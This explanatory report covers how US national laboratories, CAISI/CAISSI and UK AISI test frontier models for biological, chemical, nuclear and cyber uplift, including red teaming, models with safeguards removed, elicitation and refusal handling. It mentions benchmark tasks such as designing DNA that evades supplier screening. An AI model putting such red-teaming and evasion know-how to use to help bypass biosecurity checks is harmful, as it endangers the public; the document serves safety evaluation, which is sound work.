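# Testing AI models for capabilities that could help malicious actors: the work of national laboratories and government teams

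## National laboratories and why they test AI models

National laboratories are government-owned research laboratories, usually run by contractors. The American ones are best known for nuclear weapons and large physics machines. Since 2023, some of them have also tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to learn whether they could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The laboratories share this work with two government testing centres, one in the US Commerce Department and one in Britain, and with the companies that make the models.

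Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Advice on growing a virus, for example, can help both a vaccine developer and a terrorist. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. A safeguard is anything that stops or detects harmful use, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its answers or watching accounts for suspicious activity. Red teaming is testing in which experts play the part of a malicious user. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defines red teaming more broadly to include any structured search for flaws, including discriminatory outputs. Classified information is information that a government restricts to people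 who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. US law puts secrets about nuclear weapons in a separate category called Restricted Data.

### What the laboratories have that a company lacks

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. According to the department's *Office of Laboratory Policy*, they do research that suits neither universities nor companies because of its scope, its equipment or the mix of disciplines it needs. Universities, non-profit organisations and industrial firms manage all but one of the laboratories under contract. The department argues that contractors can hire leading scientists who would probably not work for a government laboratory. The exception, according to the department's *Office of Science Laboratories*, is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government runs itself.

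Three of the 17 laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. They employ weapons scientists with security clearances. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes their decades of archived scientific data, supercomputers that can simulate nuclear reactions and weapons effects, and closed networks for classified weapons work. Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group, cites a similar combination at Livermore (classified datasets, experimental facilities and computing power) as a reason for the public to watch the laboratory closely.

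For testing AI models, the laboratories' access to secret information matters more than the size of their computers. A company that wants to know whether its model gives correct advice on nuclear weapon design needs someone to write the questions and mark the answers. The marker has to know the right answers, which are secret. Staff without clearances would have no way of telling whether the model's confident technical answers were dangerous or nonsense. If some were right, the transcript might contain secrets that should not be on a company's ordinary computers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said in a press release quoted by the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone". Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official, told Axios for *Anthropic, feds test whether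 AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for such tests.

This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. Universities and companies have a great deal of expertise in biology, chemistry and computer security, and the Commerce Department's centre runs unclassified evaluations in those fields. There, the national laboratories contribute working lab space, where testers can watch people attempt a real procedure, and a different motive from that of companies. Edmon Begoli, who founded an AI security research centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, told The Washington Times (2024) that companies concentrate on threats to their own products, while his team can ask whether AI as a whole is developing in ways that could hurt the country. He also praised the companies' research and said the laboratory's biggest challenge was keeping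 up with everyone else's research, not "having some secret knowledge".

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written from Los Alamos, makes a more ambitious case for government testing. For decades American scientists could judge what a rival might invent by what they could invent themselves, but AI systems can cheaply search routes that no person has thought of. By the paper's rough arithmetic, half a dozen mathematicians might at best produce one promising idea for breaking a code in a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars, whereas AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars. Most of those methods will be worthless, but where checking is cheap a single success is enough. "Without trying ourselves it is not possible to know" what such a search would find, Generous, Cook and Pruet write, and they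 concede that the laboratories lack the scale of effort needed to avoid surprise. They have an interest in this argument, since they are recommending a larger programme for laboratories like their own. The work they describe is also broader than checking a commercial chatbot before release, which accounts for most of the testing on the public record.

### Capability, safeguards and likelihood

Discussions of AI and weapons tend to conflate three questions that need separate evidence: what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how likely anyone is to misuse it.

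Testers prefer to measure a model's abilities without its safeguards, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Developers therefore often give them versions with safeguards reduced or removed, as CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre, said in May 2026. Biden's 2023 order likewise classed a model as a "dual-use foundation model" if it performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so, regardless of its safeguards.

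To test safeguards, a red team instead tries to get harmful output from the model as customers use it, with its filters on. The result shows little about the model's underlying capabilities. For example, Anthropic reported that a filter it had built with NNSA distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, but that figure does not measure the model's ability to answer questions about nuclear weapons. Findings about safeguards also become outdated faster, because a company can change a filter overnight and a user who downloads an open model can try to remove its protections entirely. Generous and colleagues call guardrails "notoriously brittle" and add that open models are not far behind the industry's best and that the United States cannot control what other countries release.

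Neither kind of test measures how likely an attack is. That depends on who wants to do harm, what skills and materials they can get, and who is watching them. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, argues that physical barriers and long-established security rules substantially reduce the risk that AI adds to nuclear materials and facilities, and that biology and computer security have no such protection. The companies have an interest in a reassuring answer, but the basic point is hard to dispute, because a chatbot cannot supply plutonium. A model could do very well on a weapons physics test and barely change the chance of a nuclear attack. A more modest score in computer security could matter more, since an attacker there needs little beyond a computer and time.

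### Who does what

According to the Department of Energy's *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE*, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, and the department helps coordinate assessments of chemical, biological and other threats.

The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has had two earlier names, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Its NIST web page describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing mostly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

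The Commerce centre chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which connects it to the rest of the government. The agencies and national laboratories in the taskforce share experts and equipment, develop test methods together and hold joint red-teaming exercises.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, is the natural comparison for the American centre. Neither has regulatory powers, but UK AISI is much larger. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts its funding at almost six times the American centre's and its staff at more than three times. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the budget gap at about eightfold. The estimates probably differ because Transformer adds a share of a government loan to the American centre's yearly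 $10 million, bringing it to about $15 million. Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The British testers may have found more, or the companies' documents may just leave out the Americans' findings.

### How the arrangement came about

President Biden gave the Energy Department its testing role on 30 October 2023, in Executive Order 14110. The Secretary of Energy had 270 days to draw up a plan for developing tools and test facilities, and then had to carry it out as far as the law and available funding allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could generate outputs that posed nuclear, non-proliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to be able to assess models somewhat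 more capable than existing ones. The department could do this work only to guard against these threats, and it had to develop guardrails as well as tests.

A national security memorandum followed in October 2024 and required, among other things, testing AI models for nuclear risks. On 20 November 2024 the centre at NIST, then called the US AI Safety Institute, founded the TRAINS taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its members as the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency, or NSA), the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce was to test models in fields including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Ten national laboratories, only three of them NNSA weapons laboratories,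 joined through the Energy Department. The department's own announcement, also titled *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), lists all ten: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). TRAINS continued, perhaps partly because NIST had founded it under the 2024 memorandum, which Trump did not rescind until June 2026. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

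The centre that chairs it also continued, under new names. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers. Lutnick presented this as a turn away from regulation, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the core work stayed largely the same. In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By 28 October the centre was called CAISSI, the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

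The laboratories' current written mandate is less clear. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum, directs the Secretary of Energy and other officials to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. Its public text has no counterpart to the 2023 list of threats that the department had to test for. Executive Order 14409, from the same week, assigns classified cyber benchmarking to the NSA and other agencies without naming the Energy Department. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain the laboratories' instructions.

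### What individual laboratories are known to do

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, has the fullest public record. It has a National Security AI Office and has worked with OpenAI on safety projects, including a study of AI assistance in a working biology laboratory. In 2025 it moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network, where it runs OpenAI's reasoning models for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. NNSA (2025) lists research on guardrails against biological threats among Venado's uses, along with the study of ageing plutonium. Most of this work uses AI for weapons science and other research rather than testing AI itself. The two support each other, because cleared experts could use a classified computer that runs a company's model to question the model about secret matters.

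Much less information is available about Lawrence Livermore, in California. It belongs to TRAINS, and CSIS describes a directorate there that uses advanced computing and sensors to track the spread of nuclear weapons and protect critical infrastructure. Neither fact shows which AI models Livermore has tested, or what it tested them for.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, named Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its work on generative AI, as its representatives on TRAINS (PNNL, 2024). Baweja said the aim was to evaluate models before companies deploy them and determine "what risks, if any" they present. Oak Ridge's centre, which dates from 2023, has worked with the Department of Homeland Security and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its interests go beyond weapons. Begoli worried about an AI system with connections everywhere,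 which would give hackers more to attack and would be hard to switch off.

None of these announcements identifies a test, a score or a model that failed. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. The public has seen only a small part of the results, and publication has since slowed further. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The stop may have come late in the month or left some exceptions, because the centre's page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, according to ABC News, CAISI was still not publishing its research and had no permanent director, and its officials had been asked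 to report informally to a White House office.

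## Turning a threat into something measurable

The question of whether an AI model could help terrorists make a biological weapon is too broad to test. Testers first write a threat model, which describes who might do harm, with what skills and resources, and by what steps. They then pick out the most important steps and look for tasks they can score. The main American guidance on this work is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of voluntary guidelines written mostly for developers. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the draft until 15 March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed.

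### From a worry to a task

Measuring a threat starts with identifying who might carry it out. The U.S. AI Safety Institute separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with a doctorate or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It suggests comparing them by skill, time, access to materials and ability to get the most out of a model. One capability may need several threat models, since a criminal gang and a government, for instance, would make different uses of a tool that finds software flaws.

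People who study the problem disagree about which actor to worry about. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought AI's chief threat was to lower the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. It also reports that Anthropic stopped five attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons, and linked significant dual-use research to state actors who routinely evade its access controls. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated innovation. The choice of actor matters because a test built around novices would reveal little about what a state laboratory could gain.

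Testers next divide the project into general stages. OpenAI's stages for making a biological threat are ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar chain and notes what usually stops people at each stage, such as missing information, missing practical skill, physical difficulty or the screening of DNA orders. The bottlenecks are the stages where the chosen actor would probably fail, and testers ask which of them a model could ease. The AI Safety Institute expects models to help more readily with laboratory protocols than with getting specialised equipment. The institute also lists motivational barriers. Some people never start because the project looks too hard, and a helpful model could make it look manageable.

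The last step is to choose a task for each bottleneck that a model could ease. In computer security, testers can sometimes attempt the real task on a real system, with permission. In biology they need substitutes. One is a proxy task, which is harmless but needs the same skills as the dangerous one, such as producing a safe organism with similar properties. Los Alamos has drawn up criteria for choosing good proxy tasks. Another substitute is a single difficult step from the dangerous task. Testers can also use a task that experts are confident is much easier than the real one. A model that fails the easier task will probably fail the real one too, but passing it doesn't show that the model could do the real one.

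OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of one bottleneck, tacit knowledge, which is the practical know-how that people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some answers were known only to people who had tried the procedure themselves. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus. The models had therefore learnt things that experts assumed were hard to find in writing, though the test did not measure whether a novice could use the answers.

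Anterola and colleagues find that most existing biological tests measure planning and parts of the work on the organism itself, while there is no agreed AI-specific test for formulation or delivery. Most of the evidence therefore covers the stages where information is the main obstacle, which are also the stages where a chatbot is most likely to look impressive.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what an actor could already do with search engines, textbooks and older models. The AI Safety Institute confines its guidelines to this added risk. A model can add risk even when the information is already online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models let novices find relevant information, and put it in context, faster than they could with internet searches alone.

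Experiments that compare people using a model with people using only the internet have had mixed results. A 2024 RAND study cited by Anterola and colleagues found that access to the models of the time made no statistically significant difference to the viability of attack plans. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026) cites a later study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Better models probably explain part of the difference, though the tasks differed too.

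The measured risk also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for high biological capability compares a model with the tools available in 2021. If developers compared each model only with the one before it, the added risk could look small at every release while the total grew large. Five models in a row that each raised the chance of success by a fifth would together multiply it by about 2.5. But a fixed, older baseline overstates the risk added by releasing a new model, because it counts help that people can already get elsewhere and would still have if the developer withheld the model. Testers therefore need to compare each model with both the fixed baseline and the model before it.

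CSIS describes marginal risk as an actor's distance to harm, which it pictures as ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, regardless of how severe the harm would be. The rungs of the ladder are the actor's resources, such as money, staff, materials, expertise and access. AI can add only some of these rungs, so the same model might bring a well-equipped laboratory up to the gate but leave a novice far below it. CSIS wants evaluators to report which outcome and actor they considered, which bottleneck the model weakens, how much it changes speed, scale or the expertise required, which human and physical constraints remain, and whether defenders also benefit.

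### A worked example

Suppose a project has four stages, and a certain kind of actor has chances of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 of completing them, where each figure applies to actors who have completed the earlier stages. The chance of finishing the project is the product of the four, 0.005, or one in 200. The table shows how different kinds of help from a model would change that chance.

| Case | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole project |
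|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Help at stage 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Help at stage 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Half as much again at every stage | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.025 |

The model adds 40 percentage points at stage 1 and only 20 at stage 3, but the help at stage 3 raises the total far more because the total depends on the ratio of improvement at each stage. Half of the actors already get through stage 1, so even perfect help there could only double the total, while perfect help at stage 3 could increase it tenfold. The last row shows that modest help at every stage raises the total more than strong help at the worst bottleneck alone, so testing a single stage can mislead.

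*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models risk by combining an attack's chance of success with the number of actors, how often they attack and the harm from each success. If 20 groups each make one attempt, raising the chance of success from 0.005 to 0.015 raises the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 0.3. If the AI model also leads twice as many groups to try, the expected number is 0.6.

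Real numbers are much harder to get. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out how to turn a model's test score into the chance that an actor completes one stage of an attack. The estimator starts from the actor's success rate without AI, treats the hardest benchmark task the model has solved as its ceiling, allows for errors that a person would have to fix, and gives a best guess with the lowest and highest plausible figures. The result can still vary widely. For one kind of cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues used stage estimates from a ransomware study and calculated a 0.084 chance of completing the whole chain. Varying the estimates for just two stages within plausible limits moved that figure between about 0.05 and 0.12.

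They declined to give a number for biology because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that experts can refine their estimates but cannot check them against outcomes. In that field, the calculation is useful for deciding which stage to test, but not for forecasting attacks.

### Where the multiplication fails

The product is exact only if each chance is conditional on success at every earlier stage. Testers who measure each stage on a separate group of people do not get these conditional chances. Suppose that one group in ten is skilled, that skilled groups always clear both stage 2 and stage 3, and that unskilled groups never clear stage 3. The separate success rates can still be 0.2 and 0.1, but half of the groups that clear stage 2 also clear stage 3. The chance for the whole project is then 0.025, five times the result of multiplying the separate rates.

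Dependence can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a model helps weak actors through stage 1, the people who reach the later stages are less able on average than before, and a larger share of them will fail. The 0.009 in the table is then too high.

Actors can also try more than once. Someone with a one-in-ten chance at stage 3 who makes five independent attempts has a 41% chance of clearing it at least once, which raises the total from 0.005 to about 0.02. But repeated attempts are seldom independent. Someone who does not know what went wrong may fail the same way five times, and each attempt costs money, takes time and carries some risk of discovery. A model that diagnoses failures or makes attempts cheaper could therefore greatly increase the overall chance of success without improving the odds on any single try, and a test that allows only one attempt would miss this.

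A stage may also have more than one route through it. Anterola and colleagues point out that in biology, both acquisition and delivery can be done in several ways. If two independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 36%, so a calculation that counts only one of them understates the risk.

Finally, an actor can get past a stage by hiring or recruiting someone who has the skill. This takes money and trust, and it makes secrecy harder because every extra person may talk to the police. A model may therefore add almost nothing for a rich group with loyal experts, but it could spare an isolated person from needing a collaborator who might have given the plot away. The AI Safety Institute lists a reduced need for collaborators among the possible effects of AI assistance.

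### Why one model can matter in one field and not in another

Computer security work is usually limited by time and expertise, and a model can supply both. It can write code, run it, read the error message and try again through the night, at little cost per attempt. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete alone had been doubling every few months. Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws, so the net effect on security is less clear than the benefit to attackers. Cyber risk is the easiest to measure, because testers can build a practice network and watch a model attempt an attack from start to finish.

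Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme, because the main obstacle is getting material that no model can supply. A private person's chance of getting it is so close to zero that help with any other stage barely changes the overall chance of success. But CSIS cites a 2025 paper in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI may ease technical and practical barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear facilities. AI might also make a secret programme harder to detect. The cleared experts who test models on nuclear questions therefore have to consider both terrorists and states, and terrorists are probably the smaller threat.

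Biology lies in between. Materials and equipment are easier to get than plutonium, though suppliers screen some orders, and experts most often cite practical laboratory skill as the obstacle. Automation may reduce that obstacle. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments in which a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. When machines do the handwork, correct instructions can partly replace manual skill, and models are good at writing them. A model's value to a would-be bioterrorist who still has to work by hand depends on whether knowledge is what that person lacks.

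### The dispute over whether knowledge is the barrier

Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, makes the best recent case that written knowledge is not the barrier to making biological weapons. Even a detailed protocol leaves out what its writers know but cannot put into words. The main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon designed at a Russian institute and sent to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory received extensive protocols and samples, but production still took five years. Scientists from the institute had to work there beside the staff, and adapting the process to the site's equipment and conditions took three more years of testing. Some of the necessary knowledge belonged to the team as a whole, so no single member could have passed it on. By this argument, AI advice is one more written protocol. It may contain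 errors that a novice cannot spot, and it mostly concerns the early stages, while weapons programmes have often failed later, in scaling up and in fitting the stages together.

The strongest reply comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn pipetting and sterile technique in days with supervision or weeks without, but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They maintain that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, which many students and amateurs already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

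The two sides partly have different actors in mind. Ouagrham-Gormley draws on organised programmes that had to produce a working weapon at scale, while Jia and colleagues are thinking of one person on the easiest path. Their case depends heavily on how easy that path is, which is hard to debate in public. Most of those graduates also learnt in working laboratories with teachers at hand. Their case also complicates claims about AI, because if bench skills are easy to learn without a model, a model adds little at that stage, and its marginal risk must come from the planning and choices around the bench work.

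*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) found that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. This finding does not show whether a novice could follow the guidance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory, found no significant benefit from the models of the time, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Many readers took this as evidence that practical skill is the barrier.

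In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' notebooks and chat records. In one DNA assembly task, 60 people with access to models had requested materials and 12 succeeded. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces of DNA and another four used the wrong method, so none of these 31 could have succeeded. Better advice could therefore have prevented a wrong choice in 31 of the 48 failures. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having asked for the right materials, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle.

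If all 60 had chosen correctly and then matched the 41% success rate of those 29, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The true figure might be lower, since people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Repeating the trial with current models would be a fair test of whether knowledge or practical skill was the barrier. If it was knowledge, many more novices should now finish. If it was practical skill, they should choose the right materials and still fail.

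## Testing a model on its own: access, effort and task sets

Testing a model on its own takes days, rather than the months needed for a trial with human participants, so it is easier to complete before a release. It can show what the model knows and which tasks the model can complete, but not what a person would achieve with the model's help.

### What testers need from the developer

In April 2026 SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days. OpenAI had switched off the filter it normally runs on biological content. SecureBio tested the newer version on its question sets and on agent tasks, in which a model works step by step with software tools and sees the result of each action. Three of its biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning both versions by hand.

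Testers need the model early, while the developer can still add safeguards, although the finished model may differ from the version they tested. They need the tools that real users have, such as web search and somewhere to run code, because a model without them may fail a task it could otherwise do. They also need enough computing power to let the model work for a long time, and a version with reduced safeguards. The last is probably the most awkward for a company to grant, because it means handing over a more dangerous product. Companies and governments settle the terms of access in agreements.

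A public model that gives no useful answer to a dangerous question may lack the ability, or it may have refused. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three biology tasks, one of which was to design DNA fragments that suppliers' screening software would fail to recognise. On this task, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time and Claude Opus 4 refused more than nine times in ten, so the published results give no score for any of the four. Treating the missing scores as failures would make Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, appear better at the task than GPT-5.4.

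Partial refusals are also hard to interpret. On another of the three tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the attempts and got full marks on the rest. Its score is 100% if testers leave the refusals out and below 50% if they count them as failures. A version that never refused could have scored anywhere in between. Liu and colleagues leave refusals out, which assumes that the model would have done equally well on the attempts it refused, but those may have been the hardest ones.

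Switching off a filter does not stop all refusals, because developers also train the model itself to refuse. GPT-5.5 answered nearly everything in SecureBio's question sets, but it often refused in ABLE, a set of nine tasks that mostly involve specialised protein-design software. That left too few attempts for SecureBio to conclude much. In one ABLE task, every response included a refusal, but the model still earned marks because it also suggested a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the original task's criteria.

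Refusals also vary with details unrelated to the danger of a request. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests from the company onepot AI, found that refusals depended partly on the notation used for the molecule and on how much reasoning the model did first. Testers therefore cannot estimate a fixed refusal rate and correct for it. To measure ability, they need a version of the model that does not refuse, and they should check on harmless tasks that removing the refusals has not made the model less capable.

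### Bringing out a model's full ability

Even a model that never refuses seldom performs its best when asked a plain question. Testers therefore try to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, elicitation can improve results as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power.

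The protocol is a checklist of good practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from testing bodies in nine countries and the European Union, adds many of the practical details. Together they describe roughly this procedure:

1. Testers decide what they want to measure and run the model with simple instructions, which gives a baseline. A small pilot catches faults before they pay for the full test.
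2. They divide the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for improving the setup, and 20–30% for the final score.
3. Using only the first two groups, they look for ways to get better results. They may reword the instructions, tell the model to break the problem into parts, give it tools, generate several answers and pick the best, or set several copies of the model to criticise each other's work. They record every change, including those that did not help.
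4. They read transcripts, especially of failed attempts, and repair failures that have nothing to do with ability, such as a broken tool or an answer in the wrong format.
5. They fix the settings and run the final group of tasks, several times each. They report the score with its margin of error, the settings they used, and whether safeguards were on.

Testers can avoid mistaking luck for skill by using one group of questions to choose the model's instructions and another to score it. Suppose they try 20 sets of instructions on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every set. Chance will typically move each score by about 5 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will overstate the model's ability by about 9 points on average. Running the best-scoring instructions on new questions removes this bias.

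Reading transcripts is slow, but it catches problems that scores don't show. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from its own tests and found problems including refusals and faulty tool use. The international guide also recommends that testers compare their first results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap, because the service that runs the model may be running it in a degraded form.

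How much effort testers should put into getting a model to perform well depends on which actor the threat model describes. A novice might type a question and accept the first answer, while a state could pay engineers to build custom software around the model. A test with maximum effort estimates what the state could get from the model, but may greatly overstate what the novice could. Testers who care about both actors need to test at both levels of effort.

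### How much computing to allow

Testers measure the computing a model uses on a task in tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes, and usually stop the model after a fixed number. Until recently this limit mattered little, because models soon got stuck and extra tokens did not help. In 2026 UK AISI published evidence that this was no longer true for cyber tasks, and then tested other fields.

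AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that a model's ability looks more like a curve across token limits than a single score. On cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could complete four times out of five from about two hours of skilled human work to about 14 hours. If the score is still rising when the model reaches the limit, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

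How much a model gains from a larger token budget depends heavily on the kind of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many disciplines, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on FrontierMath rose about as much with a tenfold increase, but the study used only 12 of its problems, so each extra solution added about 8 points. On HealthBench, where models reply to medical conversations, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. Scores on two sets of programming tasks also rose little beyond the usual budgets, which were already large.

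UK AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program it has written. None of the seven benchmarks covers dual-use biology or chemistry. A DNA design task is probably like programming in this respect, because software can check the design, while a question about why a cell culture died may be more like HealthBench.

Newer models also made better use of large budgets than older ones. A limit that was high enough for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's, and tests that keep the same limit would understate the progress between them. Large budgets are expensive, but the price of a token keeps falling, so ordinary users may later be able to afford what only a rich actor can now. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report the whole curve, since its low end shows what poorer actors could get.

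Extra computing can also let a model try a task repeatedly. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each try, the chance that it fails ten independent tries in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it succeeds at least once about 89% of the time. A test that allowed only one try would show a 20% success rate.

That calculation holds only if the model has a 20% chance of solving every task, but a model can average 20% in other ways. If it always solves one task in five and never solves the rest, ten tries still give 20%. If it has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the others, ten tries bring it to about 50%. Testers can only distinguish these cases by running each task several times and looking at the results task by task.

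A user who makes repeated attempts also has to recognise the successful one. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised scores by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. Even the 9-point gain is a generous estimate, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, whether or not the model identified which one. Someone who asks a chatbot ten times for a laboratory protocol and gets only one good answer still has to work out which one it is.

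### DualChem

In October 2026 the testing company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about dual-use chemistry that it had developed with CAISSI. It covers subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale told FedScoop that it had tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67%. It also found that models usually answered questions they had identified as dual-use, and that they were no more likely to answer when the benefit was high and the risk low.

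With 600 questions, chance alone makes a score somewhat uncertain. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of 0.67 × 0.33 / 600, or about 1.9 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is twice that, about 4 points either way, so the best model's underlying accuracy is probably between 63% and 71%. Its lead over the typical model is much too large to be due to chance, but a lead of two or three points over the runner-up could be. If testers kept 30% of the questions for the final score and used the rest for elicitation, the margin on those 180 questions would be about 7 points.

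The margin accounts only for chance in which questions the set contains, not for mistakes in the answer key. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, and the model was marked wrong whenever it answered those questions correctly, a measured 67% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 70.5%.

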